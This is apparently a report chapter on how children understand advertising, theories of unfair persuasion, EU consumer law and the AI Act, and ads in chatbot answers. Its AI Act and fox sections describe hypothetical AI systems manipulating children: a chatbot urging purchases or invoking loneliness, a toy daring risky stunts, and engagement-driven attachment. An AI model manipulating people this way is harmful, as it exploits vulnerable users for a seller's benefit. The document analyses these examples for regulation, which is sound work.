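Caroline Oates, Mark Blades and Barrie Gunter of the University of Sheffield asked children about persuasion and found much less understanding of it than most earlier researchers had. Nursery World's *In brief...Young children and advertising* (2001) reported a talk in which Blades described research with 180 children aged six, eight and ten. Some six-year-olds thought commercials were there to give viewers time to get a drink or go to the toilet. Eight-year-olds thought commercials told people what was in the shops.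 According to *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review from Britain's advertising industry, none of the six-year-olds, a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds talked about advertising in terms of persuasion. Oates, Blades and colleagues (2003) later ran focus groups with children of the same ages and again found that many ten-year-olds could not explain advertising's persuasive purpose.

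The eight-year-olds were right that commercials tell people what is in the shops, but they left out why a company would pay to tell them.

Open questions may underestimate children who know more than they can put into words. In 1980 three researchers tried to avoid this problem with the kind of two-picture test that gave the lowest ages in Bjurström's review. About 80 percent of the children they tested, who were aged three to six, picked the right picture, but guessing would have given 50 percent. Several researchers, including Ballard-Campbell, tried and failed to repeat the result.

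Pictures can still help somewhat older children. In another study, 136 children aged seven and ten first said in their own words what advertising was for, then looked at pictures of possible reasons. Many more showed they understood its purpose when they had the pictures, and the seven-year-olds improved the most.

An open question probably overestimates the age at which children understand an advertiser's purpose, and a choice of pictures probably underestimates it. The open question may be the better guide for a regulator, because a child watching television has to think of that purpose without pictures to choose from.

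The age at which children can recognize an advertisement also depends on the medium. In 2009, Moondore Ali, Blades and colleagues showed 401 British and Indonesian children printed copies of invented web pages and asked them to point to the advertisements. The six-year-olds found about a quarter of them, the eight-year-olds half, and the 10- and 12-year-olds about three-quarters. Nearly all of these children would have recognized a television commercial. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on Web pages* also describes young children as far worse at recognizing advertisements on web pages than on television. Web pages lack the surface signs, such as jingles and breaks in the programme, that help a five-year-old recognize a television commercial.

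### Whether understanding protects children

The APA's argument assumes that children who understand advertising can defend themselves against it. If so, commercials should affect children less as they grow up. Livingstone and Helsper (2006), in *Does advertising literacy mediate the effects of advertising on children?*, checked this against the research on food advertising and found no sign that young children are more affected than teenagers. They suggested that advertising persuades the two groups in different ways. A cartoon character or a bright package may win over a young child, while a teenager may respond to a clever argument or an appealing lifestyle.

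This is a serious but not decisive problem for the usual view. The studies they compared used different products, advertisements and measures, which could have hidden a real difference between age groups. But anyone who justifies an age limit by saying that understanding protects older children should be able to show that it does.

One explanation, raised by the developmental psychologists Louis Moses and Dare Baldwin in 2005, is that children may have an idea and not use it. *Child development and interactive marketing*, a research memo, distinguishes three capacities: having general knowledge, working out how it applies to a particular case, and acting on it. A child can fail at any of the three. A ten-year-old may know that companies exaggerate, but when a favorite YouTube star praises a headset, the child also has to realize that this is a company exaggerating, and then stop wanting the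 headset, or at least not ask for it.

Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009), in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, tested whether children who understood advertising wanted advertised products less. They surveyed 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. To estimate how much advertising each child saw, they asked how often the child watched six programmes surrounded by many commercials. They also asked how often the child had wanted toys, food, computer games and other products after seeing them advertised. Then they showed the children three commercials and three programme clips, and asked whether each was a commercial. For each commercial, they asked whether it was meant to get the child to buy the product (selling intent) and whether it was meant to get the child to like the product (persuasive intent).

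Children who saw more advertising wanted the advertised products more, and exposure accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in how much they wanted them. Neither recognizing commercials nor understanding selling intent weakened this link. Understanding persuasive intent weakened it among children aged about 10 and over, but among younger children the link was stronger for those who understood persuasive intent.

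Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that children under 10 use up their attention following the commercial and have none left for criticizing it. Those who know more about advertising may simply take in the message more easily.

The results may also reflect some children's tendency to say yes. The right answer to every question about intent was "yes", so a child who says yes to most things would have scored as understanding advertising very well. The same child might also have agreed to having seen a lot of programmes and wanted a lot of toys. The persuasive-intent question seems to have been hard for the children, who said yes 63 percent of the time on average, when random guessing would have given 50 percent. The backfire among younger children may therefore not be real. It is easier to believe that recognising advertising and understanding its selling intent protected no one, because the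 children did much better on those questions and earlier studies had also found little protection. However, the survey measured everything at once, so it cannot show that commercials made the children want the toys.

Children's self-control may matter more than their knowledge of advertising. Lapierre (2013), in *Development and Persuasion Processing*, studied 79 American children aged six to nine and their parents. Children who were worse at working out what other people think were less likely to know why commercials are on television. But the children who asked their parents for more products, and argued with them more about it, were those who had trouble controlling their reactions to exciting things. Children with weaker executive function, the mental skills used to direct attention and check impulses, also tended to ask for more. Lapierre warns that this last result came from a large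 number of statistical tests, some of which would give positive results by chance.

Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011), in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*, drew a general explanation from these observations. Most modern advertising to children appeals to their feelings, so they watch it without thinking hard and don't think of what they know about advertising. Even if they do, they may lack the self-control to keep it in mind while looking at something exciting.

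They proposed that researchers should count two more things as advertising literacy. One is whether children use what they know when they see an advertisement. The other is a general attitude, such as disliking or distrusting advertisements, which can protect a child who isn't thinking carefully. A child who assumes that all commercials are silly doesn't have to analyze each one. But attitudes also have limits, as the study of boys' Christmas wishes suggests.

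### Labels on games and videos

If children know about advertising but don't use that knowledge, a label such as "contains advertising" might prompt them to use it. This is the best argument for labelling advertisements inside games, videos and posts, where there is no commercial break to warn them.

Labels do have some effect. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 61 papers, which was not limited to children, Martin Eisend and colleagues found that disclosing sponsored content made people more likely to recognize advertising and resist it, and led them to think less of the brand.

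An experiment with children was less encouraging. In 2019, Anna Coates and colleagues at the University of Liverpool showed YouTube videos to 151 children aged 9 to 11. One group saw a popular video maker promoting something other than food, another saw a promotion for an unhealthy snack, and a third saw the snack promotion with a notice that it was advertising. The children could then eat as much as they liked of the promoted snack and a rival brand. Compared with the group who saw no food promoted, the group who saw the notice ate 41 percent more of the promoted snack, while the group who saw the snack promotion without the notice showed no reliable difference.

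Each group had about 50 children, so this result is weak evidence that the notice made things worse. It does suggest that telling ten-year-olds they are watching an advertisement may not change what they do a few minutes later. A notice might work better if it gave the children a reason to care, or if they had more time before the snacks arrived.

Advergames raise the same doubt. These are games that companies build around their products, as McDonald's did on Neopets. In 2007, Victoria Mallinckrodt and Dick Mizerski studied young children who played one, and Rozendaal and colleagues cite the result as further evidence that understanding a company's intent doesn't necessarily make children want its product less. The children who understood that intent would have learned nothing new from a label on the game.

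### Persuasion without a claim

Reminders and lessons about advertising work best against claims. A child who hears that a toy car is the fastest in the world can remember that advertisers exaggerate. But many commercials make no such claim. The APA task force noted that children's advertising usually associates a product with fun and happiness, and gave the example of Ronald McDonald singing and dancing in a restaurant without mentioning the food.

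Nairn and Fine (2008), in *Who's messing with my mind?*, argued that the age at which children understand persuasive intent is largely irrelevant to advertising that pairs a product with something pleasant. People can come to like something because they have repeatedly encountered it in this way, without noticing the pairing or considering any reason to like it. Psychologists call this implicit persuasion. Knowing that advertisers are biased helps people discount their claims, but these ads contain few claims to discount. A 12-year-old who can explain persuasive intent perfectly may therefore still come to like the product.

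A British experiment from 2004 shows what they mean. Susan Auty and Charlie Lewis showed 105 children, aged 6–7 or 11–12, a short clip from the film *Home Alone*. One version showed Pepsi at a family meal, and the other showed no branded drink. The researchers then offered the children Pepsi or Coke. Of those who had seen the Pepsi clip, 62 percent chose Pepsi, compared with 42 percent of the others, although the clip had given them no reason to think Pepsi was the better drink.

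In *Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing*, Nairn adds evidence from brain scans that automatic and deliberate judgments rely on partly separate networks. The amygdala seems to be involved in first impressions of other people, and parts of the frontal cortex in evaluating and controlling those impressions. This fits the argument but adds little, and it matters less than the behavioral evidence, because a first impression of a stranger is not the same as a preference for a soft drink. Nairn also rejects the idea of a "magic age" after which children are safe, and suggests that some kinds of vulnerability may even increase in the teens.

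Tim Ambler, a marketing scholar, disputed the argument in the journal that had published it, and Nairn and Fine replied. Livingstone (2009), in *Debating children's susceptibility to persuasion*, commented on the exchange, including the question of whether children of 12 and under are particularly susceptible. That question is difficult for Nairn and Fine because adults also come to like things by association, and few people want to ban pleasant music from car commercials. If implicit persuasion is unfair because knowledge can't stop it, most advertising to adults is unfair too, and a critic who accepts it for adults needs some further reason to object to it for children.

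The best available reason for treating children differently from adults is self-control. Most adults who feel drawn to a car can stop, ask why, and look up the repair costs, though they often don't bother. Children and many teenagers are still developing the ability to override an impulse, so they are less protected against the same music. The argument then holds, but the difference between children and adults becomes one of degree, and a 14-year-old can be more vulnerable than a calm nine-year-old.

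### Peas arranged into a smile

A philosopher could accept everything the APA said about what children can do and still reject its conclusion. Suppose a parent gets a child to eat peas by arranging them into a smiling face. The child does not understand how the parent is persuading them and has no defense against it. If this lack of understanding were enough to make persuasion unfair, the parent would be treating the child unfairly, which is absurd.

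The example comes from *Is Child Advertising Inherently Unfair?* (2019), published in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. The article contrasts the process account of unfair influence with the inclusive account, which also requires harm or a risk of harm. It classifies the APA's argument as a process account because the task force held that fairness was an issue even when an advertisement did no harm.

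The task force did not apply this view consistently. In its report, Wilcox and colleagues observed that young children do not distinguish public service announcements from commercials, but said this was no particular concern because the announcements were benign. On a pure process account, whether the announcements were benign would not matter.

A defender of the process account can reply that the advertiser, unlike the parent, has a conflict of interest with the child. The business ethicist George Brenkert draws this distinction, and holds that sellers who use a group's special vulnerability treat its members unfairly even if nobody is harmed. An influence would then be unfair if the influencer pursues an interest separate from the target's and the target can't defend against the influence.

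*Is Child Advertising Inherently Unfair?* contains two objections to this. One is that advertisers pursue their own interests with adults too, yet people don't consider all advertising unfair. This objection overlooks that the proposal requires both a separate interest and a defenseless target. Adults usually meet only the first condition and the child with the peas meets only the second, but the child watching the toy commercial meets both.

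The other objection, a much better one, concerns why the advertiser's separate interest should matter at all. The natural answer is that people with separate interests are more likely to leave the child worse off. Parents also gain from persuading children, for instance to behave in a restaurant, and nobody minds unless the child suffers for it. If a separate interest matters because it creates a risk, the defender has unknowingly adopted an inclusive account.

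### The drugged boxer

The article tests the accounts with a boxing match. Before a championship fight, a boxer secretly puts a mild sedative in an opponent's water. The opponent has a bad first round. At the start of the second round, the boxer repents and walks away, so the opponent wins.

Nearly everyone will say that the fight was unfair from the start, even though it ended well for the victim. This seems to favor the process account. But the cheat had the opportunity and the motive to take advantage of the victim, and so put the victim at serious risk of losing. An inclusive account can therefore also call the fight unfair, if it counts risks as well as actual losses.

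| | Drugged boxer who wins | Peas in a smile | Honest commercial for a good toy, shown to a four-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process account | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Inclusive account, counting only actual harm | Fair, if the first round did no damage | Fair | Fair |
| Inclusive account, counting risk | Unfair | Fair | Depends on the risk |

The inclusive account that counts risk gives the most sensible answers to the boxer and the peas, but a different version of the boxing story is harder for it to explain. Suppose the cheat has bet on the drugged boxer, plans from the start to lose, and pulls every punch. The drugged boxer is now in no danger of losing. Most people would probably still call the fight unfair, because the drugged boxer never had the chance to compete that both had supposedly agreed to.

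If the loss of that chance counts as a harm, then a child who never had a chance to judge a commercial has also been harmed, and every flawed process is harmful by definition. The inclusive account would then be a process account under another name, and the parent with the peas would again be at fault. Another answer is that drugging someone is wrong for reasons unrelated to fairness. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also shows where the comparison with advertising fails, because the advertiser did not make the child defenseless. A closer comparison would be a boxer who agrees to fight someone who was already ill.

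Boxing also differs from buying because one boxer can win only if the other loses. If a child sees a commercial for a good toy, gets it for a birthday and enjoys it for a year, both the child and the toy company have gained. Anyone who argues against advertising to children therefore has to identify a risk to the children.

*Is Child Advertising Inherently Unfair?* goes through the candidates. Regulators can remove some harms by banning particular advertisements, such as those for unhealthy food, so those harms don't make all advertising to children unfair. Three candidates are harder to remove:

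- Advertising may make children more materialistic, and materialistic people tend to be less happy, but researchers disagree about which feature of advertising is responsible.
- Advertising leads to arguments between children and parents, but a child whose parents never refuse anything may be worse off than one who argues.
- Children may choose badly. A child who gets to pick one Christmas present in effect spends that choice, and may spend it on a toy that is much duller than the commercial suggested.

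The article concludes that nobody has yet shown advertising to children to be inherently unfair. That conclusion is reasonable, because "inherently" requires the risk to be present in every possible version of the practice. But a regulator needs to show only that a kind of advertising, as companies now do it and as parents now supervise it, is likely to leave children with bad choices. The third candidate is the most useful for this purpose, because researchers can measure how far a toy falls short of what a child expected. It is also close to the worse bargain in *Keppel*.

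The inclusive account requires a regulator to prove more, as the judges' disagreement in the Quebec case showed. But it also keeps the law from applying to parents, teachers and people who make advertisements about brushing teeth.

### Recognizing an attempt and being able to use the recognition

Applying either account requires a way to tell when the process is flawed, and the psychologists' dispute supplies two criteria. The recognition criterion is whether the people targeted by an influence can recognize it as an attempt to influence them. This is stricter than the separation criterion, because they must know that the message is biased as well as that somebody is selling something. The use criterion is whether they can call this recognition to mind at the time and let it affect what they do.

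A four-year-old who thinks a commercial is part of the cartoon fails the recognition criterion. A nine-year-old who can explain what advertisers want, but forgets it once a commercial's music starts, meets the recognition criterion but fails the use criterion. Clearer labels might help a child who knows about advertising but doesn't recognize a particular advertisement. They won't do much for the nine-year-old, who may need more time, a less exciting presentation or an adult to talk to.

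Researchers can test recognition by asking people what a message is for, as long as they allow for the different results that open questions and pictures give. Testing use is harder, because someone who recognizes a chocolate advertisement and then buys chocolate may simply like chocolate. A fair test would take people who would rather resist and compare what they do with and without the advertisement. Those who recognize it but still can't do what they had decided to do fail the use criterion.

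Many adults would fail that test some of the time, so the use criterion can't require complete resistance, and whoever applies it has to decide how much is enough. The criterion also doesn't settle whether an influence is wrong. The child eating the peas may fail both criteria, but on the inclusive account the parent has done nothing unfair.

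## European law from children's advertising to the AI Act

Two European Union laws against manipulation differ on whether a practice must be harmful to be illegal. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which governs how businesses treat consumers, can forbid a sales method even if it left nobody worse off. The AI Act of 2024 forbids manipulation by AI systems only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that sells to children through a chatbot has to obey both laws.

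### The average member of a vulnerable group

Under the Directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behavior. Professional diligence means the care and good faith that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader. A practice materially distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Unlike the FTC under the American unfairness test, a regulator applying this test does not have to prove an injury.

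Courts normally apply the test to an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, they consider an average member of that group instead, much as the FTC does in deception cases. Article 5(3) of *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) extends this protection to groups the trader did not aim at, under these conditions:

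- the group is clearly identifiable;
- its members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity";
- the practice is likely to distort the behavior of that group only;
- the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this.

Suppose a free phone game for all ages shows a crying puppy that will go hungry until the player pays €2 for its dinner. Most adults will be unmoved, but a five-year-old may believe the puppy is really hungry. The company can't defend itself by saying it made the game for everybody, because it could have foreseen how small children would react.

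The FTC's staff had no such rule in 1981, when they worried that a cereal company could claim to be addressing eight-year-olds. Under the Directive, it is enough that the company should have expected its advertising to affect younger children. A regulator also doesn't need to show that children make up a given share of the audience. The rule needs no such threshold because it doesn't ban all advertising that young children see. It only changes whose perspective a court uses to judge a particular practice.

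Article 5(3) also protects the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated claims that advertisers don't mean literally. This is in tension with the rest of the rule, since young children are the most likely to take such claims literally. A court could perhaps reconcile the two by asking whether an average six-year-old would understand that the claim is exaggerated.

The main drawback is the work involved. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, says in its guidance on the Directive that authorities must assess practices case by case. For example, they may have to find out how an average six-year-old interprets a crying puppy. The practices listed in the Directive's first annex don't need this assessment because they are unfair in all circumstances.

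### Telling children to buy

Point 28 of the Directive's annex bans any advertisement that includes "a direct exhortation to children" to buy the advertised products or to persuade their parents or other adults to buy them. An authority doesn't have to show that a child obeyed or that the product was a bad bargain. Quebec has a similar rule for packaging and magazines, where its general ban doesn't apply.

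The Directive otherwise leaves advertising to children legal. Austria's supreme court, the OGH, has held that such advertising is not forbidden in itself but becomes unfair when it includes a direct call to buy. The court considered an imperative forceful enough to count as such a call, in a case about a sticker album advertisement that told children to get the book that went with their stickers.

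One plausible reason to treat an order as worse than an attractive description is that children are used to doing what adults tell them. The ban on urging children to persuade their parents to buy something has a different purpose. It stops a company from using the child to sell to a parent who might otherwise say no.

The best-known case on point 28 concerned Runes of Magic, an online fantasy game that was free to play, though players had to pay for additional equipment. The publisher, Gameforge, advertised the equipment in German with the sentence "Grab the opportunity and give your arms and weapons a certain something" (translation by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body). A link took players to a page where they could buy the equipment.

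A consumer organization sued and lost in two Berlin courts. In July 2013 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled in the organization's favor by default judgment. Gameforge objected, and the court confirmed the ban in September 2014. The judges accepted that a company may invite children to find out more about a product. But they read this sentence as a call to buy, whether it appeared inside the game or elsewhere on the internet.

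The court also had to decide whether Gameforge was addressing children, since the game had adult players too. It relied on the advertisement's wording, which combined the informal German *du* ("you") with slang and borrowed English words that the judges considered typical of children. The law firm Osborne Clarke reported in *Stricter restrictions on online ads after German court ruling* (2015) that many people criticized the decision as too broad. The criticism was reasonable, because adults who play fantasy games also call each other *du*.

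The European Audiovisual Observatory also summarizes a later German case, in which a court allowed a game advertisement written in youthful language. The court thought the wording appealed to the fun of playing at any age, and it had no objection to a "code" that kept out "stuffy grown-ups". It also noted that the prices were clear. Judges thus reached different decisions on two advertisements for similar products, largely because they interpreted the tone differently.

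In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over Fortnite, partly for telling children to "Get it now" in the game's shop. The authority also objected to countdown timers that hurried children into buying. Some of the timers were false, because the item stayed on sale after they ran out. Epic disputed the decision. Unlike the American case against Epic, the Dutch one concerned purchases that children had been pushed into.

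Point 28 of Annex I to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive makes it unfair for an advertisement to tell children directly to buy a product or to get an adult to buy it for them. Regulators can apply this rule by reading the advertisement, without testing its effect on children. But the rule covers only direct instructions. It doesn't cover an advertisement that shows a crying puppy without telling children to buy anything, though the puppy probably influences a five-year-old more than the words "Get it now" do.

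### Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act bans a short list of uses of AI outright, and the first two entries concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers any AI system that meets three conditions:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- its aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
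- this causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a particular technique, so a regulator can use it against a system that influences children openly.

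*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these elements. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Subliminal images are the obvious example of a manipulative technique but the least useful one, because they probably don't work. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Cohen (2023) objected in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that the real danger was a machine learning system's ability to work out what a particular person is susceptible to, adjust its appeal as the person responds, and do this for millions of people. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which partly answers this objection. It still covers the exploitation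 of a vulnerability only if the vulnerability comes from a listed cause, so a lonely but otherwise ordinary adult must rely on Article 5(1)(a).

The ban can cover a system that nobody meant to be manipulative, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The distortion may be either the aim or merely the effect, and the guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training that its maker did not want. If the ban required intent, it would not cover most of what a language model might do, because no person writes the model's sentences.

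**Distortion.** The legislators took this element almost word for word from the Directive, but extended it from economic decisions to decisions of every kind, such as whether to climb a bookcase.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe the harm is, whether it builds up over time, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

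Several of the guidelines' examples involve children. One is an AI toy that keeps children interested by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that uses AI to study each child's behavior and give unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. A third is a system that fosters an unhealthy attachment in a child by simulating human feelings. The harm from the toy is a fall or a cut, while the harm from the other two is psychological, which a regulator would find much harder to measure.

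The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. An AI system may appeal to people's emotions as well as their reason if it is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it and choose freely. Manipulation mostly relies on hidden techniques that undermine this ability. The distinction works reasonably well for adults but less well for six-year-olds, who may not understand a disclosure that a system is trying to persuade them, just as they may not understand a label on a toy commercial.

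But hidden influence can be legal. Under the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of giving up cigarettes is not significant harm. The chatbot would still be manipulative according to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence.

### A fox that sells an upgrade

Suppose a quiz app for ten-year-olds has a chatbot that appears as a cartoon fox. The fox tells a girl to buy the gold pack now or ask her father for it. The pack costs €5 and contains some good quizzes. She buys it and enjoys it.

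| What an authority must show | Directive, point 28 | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A trader advertising a product | Anyone supplying or using an AI system |
| What was wrong with the method | It told children directly to buy, or to persuade an adult | It exploited a vulnerability due to age |
| Effect on behavior | Nothing | Material distortion, as aim or effect |
| Harm | Nothing | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

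The fox's message almost certainly breaks consumer law. A court would have to accept that a chatbot's reply can be an advertisement, but the Bundesgerichtshof gave no weight to where Gameforge's sentence appeared, and the Dutch authority applied the rule to text inside a game's shop.

An authority could argue that the fox exploited the girl's age and that she would not otherwise have bought the pack. But the case fails at the last step under the AI Act, because spending €5 on something she liked is not significant harm. Foo reported for Reuters in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money. Article 5 prohibits this only when the loss is serious enough, for instance if the fox continued for months and she ran up €900 on her father's card.

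If the fox gives no orders and instead tells her how lonely it will be in the gold quizzes without her, Point 28 no longer clearly applies. An authority could still use the Directive's general test and ask how this would affect an average ten-year-old, but it would need evidence, and the company would have a much better chance of winning. A developer can easily instruct a chatbot never to tell children to buy, but if the company then tunes it to increase sales, the chatbot might well end up giving replies like the fox's.

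The AI Act is more useful than the Directive when nobody is selling anything. If a toy dares a child to climb the furniture, the Directive is of little use unless the dare is part of a commercial practice, but Article 5 of the AI Act was written to address risks like a bad fall.

### Harm that is small or slow

Critics of Article 5 think its harm threshold permits the kind of manipulation that software is best at. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this objection to the 2021 draft, pointing out that harm can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold. If a game keeps a child up 20 minutes longer on each of 180 school nights, the child loses 60 hours of sleep, even though the loss on any one night is too small to complain about.

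The final Act partly addresses this, because its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. Such harms would be hard to prove. An authority would have to show that the game caused the child's lost sleep, when homework, a phone or noise at home may also have contributed. The company holds most of the data that could settle the question.

Harm can also be spread across many people. If the fox sells 200,000 unwanted packs, children lose €1 million in total, although no child loses more than €5. Under the American unfairness test, this can count as substantial injury. Article 5(1)(b) refers to significant harm to a person, which suggests that each child's loss has to be significant. The preamble also mentions harm to groups, so a court might be persuaded to add up the losses, but the wording of the article is against it.

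Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is objectionable whatever its consequences, because it deprives people of the chance to reflect on what somebody else wants them to do. On that view there should be no harm threshold, though Cohen allows that manipulation for somebody's welfare may occasionally be justified.

Defenders of the threshold reply that a broader ban would catch ordinary persuasion. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. An app might show a cartoon crocodile that looks sad until a child has brushed all their teeth. The app takes advantage of the child's age to get them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Without the harm threshold, Article 5(1)(b) would forbid it.

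Cohen contrasts manipulation with an app that uses peer pressure to help somebody quit smoking, which is acceptable because the smoker knows what the app is meant to do. That reason doesn't apply to the crocodile, because a four-year-old doesn't understand its purpose.

The AI Act needs some way to allow the crocodile, as defenders of the harm threshold say, but it could use a test other than harm. The Directive doesn't need a harm requirement because it covers only dealings between traders and consumers, whose interests may conflict. The AI Act also covers tutors, toys, health apps and governments, so it cannot assume such a conflict. Legislators could have kept the harm threshold for AI in general and dropped it for AI that sells to children. Point 28 of the Directive already prohibits one form of words without requiring harm, and nobody seems to think it bans all persuasion.

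### Where the laws stood in late 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2, 2025. A company that breaks them can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that authorities must assess each case on its facts.

Much of the news about enforcement in 2026 concerned a different part of the Act. In August the Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products. It can evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan's article from a few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday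 with a 36-person team*. These powers may help the Commission find out what a model tends to do, but national authorities are mostly responsible for enforcing Article 5 against a children's app.

Legislators have also added to Article 5. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that since December 2 the provision has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on images made without consent does not mention distorted behavior or significant harm. Legislators are evidently willing to omit that threshold when they are confident that a practice is wrong in itself.

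On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would keep the Directive's substance, including the annex, but apply directly in every member state rather than through 27 national laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. If they adopt the proposal unchanged, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself.

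The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the draft article by article, and several provisions bear on children. The draft would ban traders from running online interfaces in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". This ban may cover the lonely fox, which gives no orders and does no great harm, if courts treat what a chatbot writes as part of the interface. The draft would also ban influencers from telling minors to buy things or to pester their parents. Games would have to show what their virtual currencies are worth in real money, and keep those currencies switched off for minors until a parent approves.

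Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would also ban paid loot boxes for everyone under 18, as well as game mechanics that let minors pay to win or progress. The American order against Genshin Impact's publisher is milder because it lets younger players spend money with a parent's consent.

Two changes of definition could matter more than any of these bans. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. A company that manipulates a child into staying on an app could then be breaking consumer law even if the child spends nothing. They also welcome the recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. However, the draft counts only a misfortune or circumstance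 grave enough to impair a person's judgment. BEUC (2026), the European federation of consumer groups, had asked for a new definition of the average consumer that treats everyone as potentially vulnerable online.

Industry groups argued against a new law before the Commission had drafted it. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, maintained that existing law already covers manipulative design and addictive features, and that its broad principles adapt to new techniques without constant revision. This is partly right, because an authority could already use the general test against the fox. But a company can't easily tell from a broad principle what it may do, and an authority has to argue each case from the beginning. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, answer that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement.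 If so, prosecuting individual apps will do little to keep manipulative design out of new ones.

The draft Digital Fairness Act also deals with addictive design. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this draft and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026 on children's access to online services. Under the Digital Fairness Act, services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writing as an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The off switch is a fair example, because it will probably help those who need it least, people who have noticed that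 they can't stop and still have enough self-control to look for the setting.

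## Advertisements inside chatbot answers

Chatbot advertising is already a large business. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, their annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

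Google advertises in AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, and in AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with ordinary search results. It may also add advertising to its chatbot, Gemini. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes a vacancy for an engineering director to build advertising into the Gemini app, which would use clues from several messages to work out what a user might buy.

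*The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the American advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, surveys nine companies and lists seven (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI) as confirmed or likely to show advertisements in AI chats, use chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. It also reports that 64 percent of American teenagers have used chatbots, and that only about half of parents know that their teenagers use them.

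A company can put a labelled advertisement beside a chatbot's answer, include a sponsored product in the answer, or instruct the model to steer the conversation towards a sale. These designs differ in how easily a user can separate the advertising from the advice.

### A box below the answer

ChatGPT's advertisements usually appear in a box below the answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates this with a user who asks for help with a potluck dinner. ChatGPT gives planning tips, and below them is a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit with its price and cooking time. OpenAI is also testing a format that shows several pictures from one advertiser while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

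OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company's system chooses advertisements by comparing the conversation's topic and what the user seems to want with each advertisement's text, the page it links to and hints from the advertiser. If several advertisements qualify, their relevance and the advertisers' bids help determine which comes first. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets the user's intent over several messages and runs the auction.

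If personalization is on, the system can also choose advertisements using past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements. If it is off, the system can still use the current conversation. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health or politics.

The box should pass the separation criterion for most adults, since they can tell that somebody is selling something. Only testing could show whether it passes for children, because that depends on details, as it did with the separators on television. The system also picks advertisements that match the topic, so a child might think the advertisement for the enchilada kit is the last of the tips.

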